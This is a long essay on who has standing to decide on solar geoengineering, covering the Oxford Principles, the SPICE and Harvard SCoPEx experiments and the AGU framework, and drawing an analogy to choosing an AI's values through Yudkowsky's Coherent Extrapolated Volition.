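# Who may decide on solar geoengineering, and what the dispute implies for choosing the values of AI

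## Solar geoengineering, AI values and the meaning of standing

Solar geoengineering, which scientists and governments often call solar radiation modification, means deliberately reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. So far it exists mostly in computer models, apart from a few very small outdoor releases. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published an early report on it in 2009. Since then, scholars, states, companies and Indigenous organisations have argued over who would be entitled to decide on it, because one decision would change the climate for everyone.

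Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. If an AI system came to affect everyone on Earth, somebody would have to choose its values, and it is far from obvious who that could be. The dispute over solar geoengineering has gone further in practice, and there is a record to learn from because people have written rules, planned experiments and stopped some of them.

### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

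The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, and the idea comes from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo threw about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by around 0.3°C at the peak, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review of the science for policymakers. The effect faded within a few years, so stratospheric aerosol injection would use aircraft to supply aerosols continuously.

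The aircraft would release sulfur dioxide, or ready-made particles, into the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 8 km near the poles and 20 km in the tropics. Over about a month the gas turns into tiny sulfate particles. The Earth already reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, and the particles would raise that share slightly by scattering more light back to space, so the planet would absorb less energy and cool. Clouds and rain clear particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere they typically last one to two years, long enough for winds to carry them around the globe.

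The scale is large but not far-fetched. The Royal Society puts 1°C of cooling at around 1,800 take-offs a day, with 15 tonnes on each flight, compared with about 650 take-offs a day at London Heathrow. That comes to just under 10 million tonnes a year. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* uses a similar ratio, 20 million tonnes for 2°C. Cooling per tonne probably falls at higher doses, because extra sulfur makes bigger particles, which scatter light less well and fall sooner. Today's large-payload aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where the particles come down faster.

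Greenhouse gases trap outgoing heat, whereas the particles reduce incoming sunlight, so even a programme that got the global average temperature exactly right would not cancel the effects of warming equally everywhere. The difference is clearest in rainfall, since solar geoengineering would reduce the global average by more than the same cooling achieved through lower greenhouse gas concentrations. The particles also absorb and emit heat in the stratosphere, which changes tropical clouds and rain independently of surface cooling. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) examines this effect.

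The effects also depend on where aircraft inject the particles. If they inject them into only one hemisphere, that hemisphere cools and the tropical rain belt shifts towards the warmer one, causing drought in the areas it leaves. Volcanic eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere have caused drought in the Sahel this way. In climate models, roughly equal injections on both sides of the equator avoid the worst of the shift. But the models differ considerably on regional rainfall, and around 60% of the world's people live in the monsoon regions of the Northern Hemisphere. The Royal Society cannot rule out that some places would end up worse off, and it cannot identify which places those would be.

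Even afterwards, it might be hard to tell whether the programme had worked. The same review reproduces four simulations of temperature in Beijing with the same emissions and the same injection plan from 2035, differing only in natural variability. Over the first ten years of injections, the city cools in one run, holds steady in another and warms in the other two. A resident of a warming Beijing could reasonably think the programme had failed, even if it was working as planned.

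Stopping suddenly is another problem, because the particles mask warming without removing its cause. About a fifth of any pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air after 1,000 years, while the particles are mostly gone within a few. If the flights ended abruptly, the masked warming would return, at least half of it within the first decade. For a programme masking 1°C, that means 0.5°C or more in ten years. Ecosystems and societies that might cope with gradual warming may not cope with this jump, known as termination shock, and *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) raises the possibility that it could be far worse than today's comparatively steady warming. The Royal Society estimates that a sudden stop would cause faster warming than in recent decades once the programme was masking as little as 0.4°C.

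A pause of a few months, or even a year, should not cause a strong termination shock if the flights then resume, and a slow phase-out would avoid one. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) lists the quick return to earlier conditions among the arguments for the technology, as flexibility, and termination shock among the arguments against. Both can be true, because a small programme that ends early is easy to reverse, unlike a large one that has run for fifty years while emissions rose. Whoever starts such a programme also makes a choice for the people who will inherit it, perhaps for centuries.

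This is why no country can opt out. A government can refuse to host the aircraft, but it cannot keep the particles out of its sky, and a shift in the rain belt would still affect a country in the hemisphere without injections. Nobody can choose one global dose for India and another for Brazil. If the world declines to deploy, that choice also applies to everyone, and a country that badly wanted the cooling goes without it unless it acts alone.

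### Experimenting, developing and deploying

Arguments about whether to "do" solar geoengineering often run together three decisions: to experiment outdoors, to develop the technology and to deploy it.

*Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, describes small-scale outdoor experiments as releasing between one kilogram and one ton of material, though some release none. Intermediate experiments could release up to 1,000 tonnes, about a ten-thousandth of what a year of 1°C cooling would take. The tests so far appear to have had negligible direct environmental effects.

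Developing the technology means building the aircraft, particles and instruments needed to deploy it and detect what happened. Some estimates that Poulin cites put the infrastructure two decades away, though other researchers think existing aircraft flying lower could start sooner. Development matters politically even if nothing is released, because it changes who is able to act. Deployment is the step that alters the climate, and it requires releasing millions of tonnes of material every year for as long as anyone wants the cooling to last.

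The UK government supports responsible research on solar geoengineering but opposes deployment and has no plans for it. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former senior ministers, took a similar position in 2023. It called for a moratorium on deployment and large experiments but wanted small experiments to continue. A moratorium is a suspension that can end once stated conditions are met.

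The main reason for doubt is lock-in. Contributors told POST they worried that money, careers and equipment could build up behind one path until deployment became the natural next step. A kilogram of chalk released from a balloon concerns hardly anyone except the people underneath it, as long as stopping later remains realistic. Otherwise, the first release is an early part of a decision about everyone's climate, and people thousands of kilometres away have some reason to demand a say. Opponents have stopped several experiments, which counts against the strongest version of the worry, although a project with a handful of staff is much easier to stop than an industry.

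### What standing is

Standing is a recognised claim to be heard on a decision, to refuse it or to make it. In court, for example, a person has standing to bring a case if the court accepts that the matter is theirs to bring. A claim is recognised when other people treat it as binding on them even if they dislike what the claimant wants. Much of the geoengineering dispute is about claims that some parties recognise and others reject, so the useful question is usually which claims *ought* to be recognised, and why.

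Standing is easy to confuse with power. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began launching balloons of sulfur dioxide from Mexico, and later moved to Nevada and California. Poulin recounts that the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons. That amount has no measurable effect on the climate. The company was able to launch balloons, but that ability gave it no claim on anybody's agreement.

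Legal permission differs from standing. No binding treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering, so much of it may be lawful by default, but the lack of a law doesn't give anyone standing to decide on it. A permit also doesn't settle the matter for people outside the jurisdiction that issued it, because their climate would change too.

Expertise is a harder case because it deserves real weight. On 21 September 2026 David Keith, a geophysical scientist at the University of Chicago, told a panel organised by the publisher Frontiers that 25 years of research had found no "showstopper" risks, and that the harms of modest, balanced cooling looked small beside the benefits (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, Frontiers, 2026). If he is right about the physical effects, he is an excellent person to ask what a given dose would do. But that knowledge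 doesn't settle how much cooling people should want, or which of them should carry the remaining risk. Keith himself acknowledged "legitimate concerns about governance".

Finally, standing is different from being right. Someone might know the best amount of cooling and still lack the standing to impose it, just as a voter who chooses badly was still entitled to vote. Being right may be enough in a true emergency, but that is a view about when standing may be overridden, so it assumes that standing is separate from being right.

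Claims to standing vary in strength. A resident at a planning hearing has standing to be heard, so the planners must listen to her objection to a new road, but they may still build it. Standing to refuse is stronger because it includes the power to block a proposal, though not to choose an alternative. In May 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted to halt an experiment in which University of Washington researchers were spraying sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. The council could stop the spraying on its waterfront, but it could not have ordered the university to run a different experiment. Standing to decide includes the power to choose among options. ARIA, a British public research funder, has this power over its own programme, for which it selects the outdoor experiments it will fund.

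A patient can refuse an operation and leave other patients free to have one, but nobody can opt out of the global climate, so a person who could refuse a change to it would be refusing for eight billion others, some of whom may badly want it. Anyone arguing that people have a claim must therefore also establish what kind of claim it is.

### Choosing values for an AI

An AI value choice is a decision about which values, or whose values, an AI system with worldwide effects will serve. Developers already shape what their systems help with, what they refuse, and whose interests come first when people want different things. If a system is one product among many, a person who dislikes its values can often use another. Switching is not a remedy if the system's effects reach people whether or not they use it.

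An early and extreme version of the problem appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute. He imagined an AI powerful enough to settle the future of the species. He did not think its programmers should write their own morality into it, because they were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed instead an idealization procedure that works out what people *would* want if they were better informed and had reflected more, so that the AI can serve those wants.

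In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but would not get him the diamond, and a better-informed Fred would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky wanted to make this kind of correction for all of humanity at once, with much larger corrections than the contents of a box. His later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* states the proposal more plainly. The AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would then act to the extent that most of these idealized people would predictably want the same things.

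Somebody has to write this procedure, even though it looks like a way of letting everybody choose. Suppose a company picks the values itself, and critics ask by what authority. If it appoints a panel instead, they can ask who chose the panel. If it holds a worldwide vote, they can ask who decided who could vote, what the question was and how the votes were counted. If it uses an idealization procedure, they can ask who decided what counts as "better informed" and whose wishes to include. The regress arises because any procedure for choosing the choosers needs an authority of its own.

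Yudkowsky wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and later that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His own design starts from the people alive today and lets idealized versions of them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. That may well be sensible, but it is Yudkowsky's own decision, and it gives chimpanzees no claim at the start.

One of his answers is a test of fairness. A programmer should strike the adviser's name from any advice about who should rule, because a principle that favours only its proposer gives nobody else a reason to accept it. Another is that the starting rule only has to be good enough, because the procedure can rewrite itself. If idealized humanity would prefer a legislature, or no such AI at all, the AI should give way to that. He rejected a design that simply gave each individual their own wish because it could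 never revise its rules for how individuals affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

The fairness test does bear on standing, but mainly by disqualifying people who nominate themselves. Self-correction bears on whether the outcome would be good. If every reasonable starting rule led to the same outcome, it would hardly matter who wrote the first one. Yudkowsky conceded that different starting rules might lead to different outcomes, each optimal by its own criterion, and said he could accept that as long as the outcome was a nice one. Someone who would have preferred another of those outcomes might still ask who had the right to choose the starting rule.

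Solar geoengineering has a similar regress, because somebody would have to choose the body that sets the world's temperature, and somebody would have to choose whoever makes that choice. In geoengineering, though, people have tried to end the regress in practice through public participation, the consent of affected peoples, voting rules and proposals that nobody should proceed. The question is whether any of these attempts shows who may choose an AI's values, or whether they can only rule some choosers out.

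## The Oxford Principles: public good and public participation

The Royal Society's 2009 report called for rules to guide geoengineering research and any deployment, and a committee of the British House of Commons opened an inquiry into what those rules should be. On 10 December 2009 five academics sent the committee a five-page reply (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009). *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* proposed five principles that soon became known as the Oxford Principles.

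Steve Rayner, who studied how societies deal with new science, and Julian Savulescu, an ethicist, were both at Oxford. Catherine Redgwell was an international lawyer at University College London, and Nick Pidgeon was a psychologist of risk at Cardiff. Tim Kruger directed the Oxford Geoengineering Institute and worked on getting the ocean to absorb more carbon dioxide. Their principles apply to geoengineering in the broad sense, which includes removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight, so their wording has to cover both a machine on an industrial estate and a layer of particles around the planet.

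In March 2010, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave the principles their first official backing in *The Regulation of Geoengineering*. It endorsed all five but wanted more detail on several. It asked for a definition of "public good" and asked whether and how affected people could veto or alter a test. The UK Government was less enthusiastic in its *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010). Ministers welcomed the outline, said the details needed more discussion, and broadly agreed with only one principle by number, the fifth. They also wanted exceptions to open publication for commercial rights, security and personal confidentiality, although the committee had said that disclosure should be unqualified.

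Later accounts overstate the government's support for the principles. The original five and the philosopher Clare Heyward explained their thinking at length in *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward et al., 2013), where they wrote that the government had endorsed the committee's report, including the principles. *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, a University of Oxford case study meant to demonstrate the impact of its research, goes further and claims that the government accepted them as policy.

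### The five principles

The numbering does not imply any order of priority.

1. *Geoengineering to be regulated as a public good.* Companies may take part, but public bodies should regulate the techniques in the public interest.
2. *Public participation in geoengineering decision-making.* Researchers should inform and consult the people their work affects, and ideally get their consent.
3. *Disclosure of geoengineering research and open publication of results.* Researchers should disclose their plans and publish all their results, including negative ones.
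4. *Independent assessment of impacts.* Someone other than the researchers should assess the environmental and socio-economic effects, through regional or international bodies if those effects could cross borders.
5. *Governance before deployment.* Nobody should take a decision on deployment until robust governance structures exist.

Principle 3 covers computer models as well as field tests, and Rayner and colleagues rejected any exception for national security. Their reason was that even people with no direct say in a decision are owed information about it, because withholding it fails to acknowledge their moral status.

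Principle 5 does not recommend deployment. A problem for the principle is that an experiment able to show whether a technique works might have to be so large and last so long that it would itself be deployment. The paper also predicts that people would blame the test for unusual weather during it, such as severe floods.

### What "the benefit of all" could mean

Economists use "public good" for something that reaches everyone whether or not they pay for it, like street lighting. Global cooling would also reach everyone, including people who did not want it. Rayner and colleagues meant something closer to the general good. They wrote in 2013 that people should manage the global climate jointly, for the benefit of all, with appropriate consideration for future generations.

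"The Oxford Principles" proposed a presumption against exclusive private control of the technology, which might sometimes mean refusing to patent a discovery, as happened with the Human Genome Project. The proposal was not anti-business, but Sir David King, a witness to the Commons inquiry, still worried that weak patent protection would put off investors in carbon removal. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee shared his concern.

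The phrase "the benefit of all" is harder to define. Rayner and colleagues mentioned three readings without choosing one. The strictest requires that everyone benefit equally. Another, the Pareto criterion, allows benefits to vary as long as nobody ends up worse off overall. The weakest, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, allows some people to lose as long as the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

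An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose the world has three equally populated regions: one hot, one mild and one that depends on its monsoon. Governments are considering three sizes of programme. The numbers are each region's annual gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with no programme.

| Programme | Hot region | Mild region | Monsoon region | Total | Equal benefit | Pareto | Kaldor-Hicks |
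|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +10 | +10 | +10 | +30 | passes | passes | passes |
| Medium | +25 | +15 | +2 | +42 | fails | passes | passes |
| Large | +60 | +30 | −20 | +70 | fails | fails | passes |

Only the small programme benefits everyone equally. The medium programme passes the Pareto test because every region gains, though the monsoon region gains only slightly. The large programme fails that test because the monsoon region loses 20. But the hot and mild regions together gain 90, so they could compensate the monsoon region in full and still be 70 ahead. The large programme therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, even if they never pay that compensation.

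Equal benefit can give perverse results, even though it sounds the fairest. It would pass a weak programme worth 1 to each region and reject the medium programme, which is better for every region. Kaldor-Hicks has the opposite fault, since it favours the largest total, which here comes from the only programme that harms a region. It also counts losses in money, although a loss of 20 billion that a rich region could absorb might cause a famine in a poor one. Maarten van Aalst, another witness to the inquiry, warned that economic assessments tend to overlook the most vulnerable groups, who count for little in them.

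The result of the Pareto test depends on what "worse off" is compared with. Suppose that, relative to today's climate, the monsoon region would lose 30 a year from warming alone and 28 under the medium programme. The programme would leave the region 2 better off than unchecked warming would, but 28 worse off than in the climate its farmers remember. King told the committee to judge geoengineering against the warming that would otherwise happen. That comparison is reasonable for choosing the best available future, but less obviously reasonable to the people losing 28, especially if other countries caused the warming.

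John Virgoe, who had written on the international governance of geoengineering, asked the committee who "the public" was supposed to be, and pointed out that some populations might benefit from climate change and would not want it reversed. If one cold region gains from warming, any cooling makes it worse off than it would have been without the programme, so every programme fails the Pareto test. The test, meant to protect the vulnerable, would then protect those who benefit from warming.

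Rayner and colleagues seem to want more than Kaldor-Hicks, because elsewhere in the 2013 paper they call for a mechanism to compensate people who lose from a decision to deploy. If the winners actually paid the monsoon region 20, the large programme would leave nobody worse off. But the payment depends on working out who lost what because of the programme, and Research Councils UK, which represented Britain's public research funders, told the committee that it would sometimes be difficult to trace climate effects to a particular act of geoengineering. In the Royal Society's simulations of Beijing, natural variability alone determined whether the city cooled or warmed in the first decade, and a court would have trouble setting damages on that evidence.

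All three readings of Principle 1 are about outcomes. The monsoon region might gain 10 from the small programme, and its people might still object that nobody asked them. Principle 1 does not address that objection.

### Who counts as affected

Principle 2 deals with standing more directly. It would require researchers, wherever possible, to "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of, those affected". Notification would inform a farmer under the flight path, consultation would give her standing to be heard, and a consent requirement would give her standing to refuse. Because "ideally" applies only to consent, researchers who notified and consulted people but went ahead over their objections would fall short of the ideal, yet arguably still comply with the principle.

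Who must be consulted depends on the technique. Capturing carbon dioxide and burying it within one country would probably need agreement only at the national or local level, but injecting particles into the stratosphere "will likely require global agreement", according to the memorandum. Because the memorandum is about research, this would, read literally, require the whole world to agree before anyone released a kilogram of chalk. Rayner and colleagues probably did not intend this, since in 2013 they wrote that more people should have a say as work moves from computer simulations to large field trials. They also never specified what global agreement is. It could mean a treaty that every state signs, a vote at the United Nations or something looser, and these would give very different powers to a small country that objected.

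Principle 2 rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that those affected by a decision should have a say in making it. Its appeal is clearest when a decision's effects cross borders. A government answers to its own voters, but if its aircraft shifted the tropical rain belt, most of the people losing their rain would be foreigners who could not vote it out. The all-affected principle gives them a claim to a say in the decision, which democracy within one country does not.

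Applying it is harder, partly because whom a decision affects depends on the options being considered. People in the Sahel have good reason to fear drought if aircraft inject particles only in the Northern Hemisphere, but if the injections are balanced across the equator, the main losers may live elsewhere. So someone has to draw up the options before anyone can work out whom to consult, which means that people nobody chose will already have made an important part of the decision.

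For full deployment this hardly matters, since everyone is affected under any option. But even then, the principle gives everyone "a say" without specifying how large it should be, or whether a rice farmer who depends on the monsoon should have a larger say than an office worker who would barely notice a change. The principle is mainly useful for identifying who has been left out.

Rayner and colleagues also asked, without answering, whether a decision affects people only through its material effects or also by offending their moral or cultural beliefs. They observed that counting beliefs would give more people a say and make the process less manageable. That is true, but the inconvenience of consulting people does not show that they have no claim to be consulted.

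Many people feel what the geoengineering researcher David Keith described in 2000 as an "underlying feeling of abhorrence" at the idea of engineering the climate, and it would be odd to tell them that the decision doesn't affect them because their crops are unharmed. But if offence is enough to count as being affected, anyone can qualify simply by caring. A religious majority could claim a say over a minority's worship on the same grounds. Offence can also be a reason for geoengineering, since other people might be just as appalled if rich countries refused to cool a planet they had heated.

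A workable compromise would entitle people to be heard because of their beliefs, but not to refuse on that basis alone. The case for a right to refuse is strongest when a belief is part of a way of life that depends on the thing being changed, which is close to what some Indigenous organisations argue. Rayner and colleagues did not adopt this compromise, although they wrote that outdoor experimenters should consider the views of everyone who might be "directly affected", and "directly" suggests material effects. The issue matters most for small experiments, because a harmless test might affect people only by offending their beliefs. Deployment would affect everyone materially, so nobody would need to cite offended beliefs to get a hearing.

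### Whether anyone can say no

The Commons committee had asked whether affected people could veto a test. Three years later, Rayner and colleagues replied that it was neither possible nor desirable to settle this in advance, because countries differ in their political and legal cultures and in how they understand consent.

"The Oxford Principles" describes three forms that consent might take. In some places, people may accept consent revealed by market behaviour, as when buying a product suggests that the buyer is content with it. Elsewhere, they will expect explicit, informed consent. Under the third form, which the paper calls hypothetical consent, people count as having agreed to the decisions of an authority they accept as legitimate, even decisions they dislike.

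This flexibility makes sense for a national project, such as a power station. For stratospheric injection, two of the three kinds of consent seem unattainable. People cannot reveal their consent through what they buy, because they cannot choose a different sky. Hypothetical consent needs an authority that people already accept, and no institution has such authority over the world's temperature. That leaves explicit consent, and it is hard to see how anyone could obtain it from eight billion people.

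Public participation has been far more limited in practice. The government's 2010 response describes a public dialogue on geoengineering in which around ninety people attended workshops in Birmingham, Cardiff and Cornwall. Researchers can learn a lot from such workshops about what worries people, and can change their plans in response, but the workshops cannot produce anything close to global agreement. Virgoe had already asked how to prevent the public in some countries from having better access to the decision than the public in others.

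Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and can be overridden. This fits the word "ideally" in the Oxford Principles, though many critics of geoengineering would prefer that it didn't. Someone would still have to decide when to override a refusal, and their right to make that decision would also need defending.

### Stage gates and the SPICE test

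To put the principles into practice, Rayner and colleagues proposed stage gates, which are reviews that a project must pass before moving on. The stages run from computer simulation through laboratory work and outdoor tests to any deployment. Before each stage, the project's researchers would write a protocol explaining how they would satisfy each of the five principles. A competent third party would examine the protocol and could withhold approval.

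Who reviews a project would depend on the stakes. A university ethics committee might be enough for computer modelling, while an outdoor experiment might need review by the funding body or an independent panel. If the effects could cross borders, the review should include representatives of all potentially affected countries. For a large stratospheric test, that would presumably mean every country, and the paper does not explain what voting procedure they would use.

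Stage gates are meant to deal with an old difficulty in regulating technology. Nobody knows early on what a technology will become, and by the time people find out, it may be too entrenched to change. A series of reviews lets people learn as they go and stop before they have committed too much.

Britain tried this with SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million research project funded by the government. Part of the plan was to test a possible delivery system by pumping water up a one-kilometre hose to a balloon and spraying it into the air, far below the stratosphere.

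When news of the test came out in September 2011, Oxford's geoengineering programme called for an international code of conduct for research (Oxford Martin School, *'Oxford Principles' vital for geoengineering research*, 2011). Environmentalists protested against the test. After a stage-gate review, it was postponed to allow more engagement with the public and other interested groups, and in May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, abandoned it.

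He said the decisive problem was a potential conflict of interest over a patent application. *A charter for geoengineering* (2012), Nature's editorial on the cancellation, says he also cited public engagement and the lack of overall governance. According to the journal's news report, the applicants were Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop that led to it. Both said they had been open about the patent before SPICE won its funding, and nobody suggested that they had acted improperly, but some members of the team had only recently found out about it.

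Rayner and colleagues concluded that the stage gate had been easy to use and had served its purpose well, and that the test ended for other reasons. Their praise for the stage gate seems fair with respect to the delay, because the review made the researchers stop and talk to people before spraying anything. The stage gate did less well on ownership. Principle 1 is supposed to bring private claims on the technology into the open, yet part of the team learned of this one only after the review had postponed the test.

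The SPICE test would have materially affected people only by producing some drizzle. People objected because of what the hose might lead to, and if only material effects counted, almost none of them would have had a claim to be consulted. The organisers consulted people anyway, but the reviewers and the project's leader kept the power to refuse, so the protesters had influence without a recognised right to stop the test.

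### Objections and replies

Nature's editorial called the principles excellent but vague, and said they could not guide specific experiments. Rayner and colleagues answered that the vagueness was deliberate. They argued that lawyers can apply due process even though it is also an abstract principle. Nobody can list in advance everything that would make a doctor negligent, but most patients would be alarmed if there were no rule against negligence. They expected detailed protocols for each technology to supply the specifics.

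This is a good answer for disclosure, where it is usually clear whether a team has published its results, but it is weaker for consent. Negligence has a precise enough meaning because courts have decided thousands of cases and can enforce their decisions. Nobody has that role in a dispute between a researcher in one country and an objector in another, so the vague parts of Principle 2 may stay vague.

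Other critics thought the principles assumed too much. Rayner and colleagues openly presupposed that at least some research should take place. They argued in their memorandum that refusing to investigate geoengineering would not make anyone less likely to resort to it, and would only leave them knowing less when they did. ETC Group (2009), a campaigning organisation, had already told the Royal Society that it was alarmed by official willingness to allow real-world experiments without global rules, which it thought should require unanimous agreement. It wanted the Commons committee to rule out experiments outside the laboratory. King, who did not oppose geoengineering in general, wanted a temporary ban on solar geoengineering.

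The committee replied that a ban would take a long time to negotiate, might be impossible to enforce and could drive tests into secrecy. These are serious practical points, but they do not fully answer the objection. Someone who thinks the research should not happen at all can use the principles to argue about how to conduct it and hope that a reviewer turns down one project after another, but the principles include no stage at which the public decides whether to have the programme. The authors did say that other people could reformulate or replace the principles, and presumably that includes the assumption behind them.

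Five unelected academics at British institutions wrote the Oxford Principles, proposing rules for a decision that would affect the entire world. In their defence, anyone can make a proposal, and they called the principles a draft and a starting point in their memorandum. They also kept no special role for themselves, so the principles would pass Yudkowsky's test of striking the adviser's name from the advice. An elected committee then examined the principles in public, although it belonged to only one country's parliament.

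That defence works while the principles remain a proposal. It weakens as they become the standard starting text for later drafters, because whoever writes the first draft strongly influences which questions come up. Farmers in the Sahel, for example, might have left out the word "ideally".

In 2018 the philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière published an alternative, the Tollgate Principles. They thought the Oxford Principles had many merits but dealt mostly with procedure, and treated it largely as a means to other ends. This criticism fits some of the principles better than others. Rayner and colleagues stress that public trust is hard to win back once lost, and Oxford's case study describes public engagement as an important factor in the "social licence to operate". These are instrumental reasons for consulting the public, but the argument that secrecy fails to respect people's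 moral status is not instrumental.

The three-region example shows why procedure might not be enough. Researchers could publish everything about the large programme, commission an independent assessment, consult widely and have governance in place, and the monsoon region would still lose 20 billion a year. Gardiner and Fragnière wanted questions of justice, respect and legitimacy to be explicit from the start. Their Tollgate Principles are meant to be conditions that anyone must meet to claim to be ethically serious about pursuing solar geoengineering.

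Principles that ask for more are harder to agree on, though. Nearly everyone can accept that researchers should publish their results, but people disagree about what justice requires, so the more a set of principles settles about justice, the more it matters who wrote it. One critic, Briggle, warned in 2018 against the "Toll Keepers". Gardiner and Obst (2026) reply in *Beware the Toll dodgers* that the people to worry about are those who would dismiss ethics. They do not claim that the Tollgate Principles are final.

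### The American Geophysical Union's framework

The most ambitious successor so far comes from the American Geophysical Union (AGU), the world's largest association of Earth and space scientists. Its *Ethical framework aims to counter risks of geoengineering research* (2024) describes two years of work, an advisory board of more than 40 experts that included Gardiner, and contributions from hundreds of people around the world. AGU can therefore answer the charge of self-appointment much better than five academics could, although it still chose whom to invite.

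The framework also has five principles. Public participation, transparency and independent review are familiar, but others are new. Researchers should not present geoengineering as an alternative to cutting emissions, and before they start, they should consider whether their work would shift climate impacts from one group to another. This last requirement comes close to the worry behind the Pareto test, except that researchers only have to consider the shift, not avoid it.

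The largest change is to consent. The Oxford Principles say that researchers should "ideally" obtain consent from everyone affected. The AGU framework drops the "ideally", but only for Indigenous Peoples. If a project is likely to affect them, researchers should obtain their "free, prior and informed consent", a standard from Indigenous rights law. Other affected groups should be included in discussions of the purposes and design of the research, but the framework does not require their consent.

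This seems to have become stricter during drafting. An earlier consultation draft, AGU's *Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research*, offered communities near an outdoor experiment advance notice and a chance to comment, and promised vulnerable groups a part in designing how researchers would engage with them. The draft acknowledges building on the Oxford Principles, and its guidance on governance lists them among the standards that outdoor experiments could meet. Its guidance specific to solar geoengineering lists the Tollgate Principles and the recommendations of a 2010 conference at Asilomar, California, but omits the Oxford Principles, perhaps by accident.

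AGU is also stricter about review. It says that if a technology carries significant risks, funders should require an independent body to approve the research beforehand, with closer scrutiny for larger or riskier work. Duncan McLaren, who helped to write the framework, welcomes this in Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research*, as well as AGU's recognition that even computer modelling can carry political risks. The Commons committee had seen no need for international regulation of modelling if researchers followed a code of practice. McLaren also warns that a respectable set of ethical rules could make geoengineering look like a normal part of climate policy and give governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly.

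Like the Oxford Principles, the framework is voluntary. Public funders can attach conditions to their grants, and McLaren noted that ARIA, the British funder, had promised some ethical oversight of its field experiments through a new committee. But a company that needs no public grant can launch balloons without following any of the ten principles. McLaren points out that companies such as Make Sunsets and Stardust Solutions answer first to their customers or investors, and he thinks that applying ethical standards widely will probably require an agreement between governments.

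## How the Harvard balloon test was stopped

In 2014, two years after the SPICE team gave up its hose test, researchers at Harvard University first proposed releasing particles in the stratosphere itself. Frank Keutsch, a chemist, led the project, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), with David Keith, who was then at Harvard. SCoPEx would have been the world's first outdoor experiment on stratospheric aerosol injection, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), an article by members of the committee that oversaw it. The researchers abandoned the project in 2024 without ever flying the balloon.

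### What the researchers wanted to measure

Keutsch's laboratory warned that computer models might make solar geoengineering look too good. The models have to represent how freshly released particles interact with one another, the surrounding air and radiation. Parts of this were highly uncertain, and the team wanted to measure them directly.

A balloon would carry a gondola of instruments to an altitude of about 20 kilometres. Airboat-style propellers would stir the air behind the gondola into a plume about one kilometre long and 100 metres across, and the team would release 100 grams to 2 kilograms of material into it. The gondola would then travel back through the plume at walking speed to see what had changed. The researchers hoped to watch the same patch of air for more than 24 hours, which an aircraft could not do.

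The team planned to release calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, first. Sulfates, the usual candidate, destroy ozone and heat the stratosphere. Calcium carbonate should absorb far less radiation and might do less damage to ozone, but it does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knew how it would react there. The team might also release sulfates, but less than an airliner emits in one minute. Keith expected ozone inside the plume to fall by less than 3%, according to Scientific American's *Pandemic Leads Geoengineering Experiment to Move from U.S. to Sweden*.

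The Keutsch Group insisted that SCoPEx was an experiment, not a test. It would study how particles behave, whereas a test would check whether deployment equipment works. The researchers said they had chosen a balloon partly because a real programme would probably use aircraft. The distinction is fair as far as hardware goes, but the experiment was still connected to deployment, because flights showing that chalk spares the ozone layer would have removed one of the main arguments against deploying.

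The team also avoided the patent trouble that had helped to end SPICE. At least ten of its key members personally promised not to file patents connected with the project. Harvard paid for the hardware and flights from internal research funds. Its wider solar geoengineering programme, whose donors included Bill Gates, refused anonymous gifts.

### From the United States to Kiruna

The researchers first planned to launch in the United States with the American balloon company Raven Aerostar. By their account, the company cancelled because it could no longer obtain launch services, and the pandemic and other scheduling problems ruled out the other American operators for early summer 2021. The team also needed a landing on solid ground to recover and reuse the gondola. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation could meet these needs at Esrange, its launch site near the Arctic town of Kiruna. Keutsch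 said working in Sweden would also bring in more international collaborators.

Kiruna lies in Sápmi, the homeland of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and the Kola Peninsula. The Saami Council, a non-governmental organisation of Sámi associations, explains the move differently. Its petition against the project, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, states that Indigenous peoples in the United States had stopped earlier plans there because the tests would violate a sacred relationship between earth and sky. The Keutsch Group mentions no such objection. Indigenous opposition may have affected an earlier plan, but the team's explanation of the 2021 move is more specific, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

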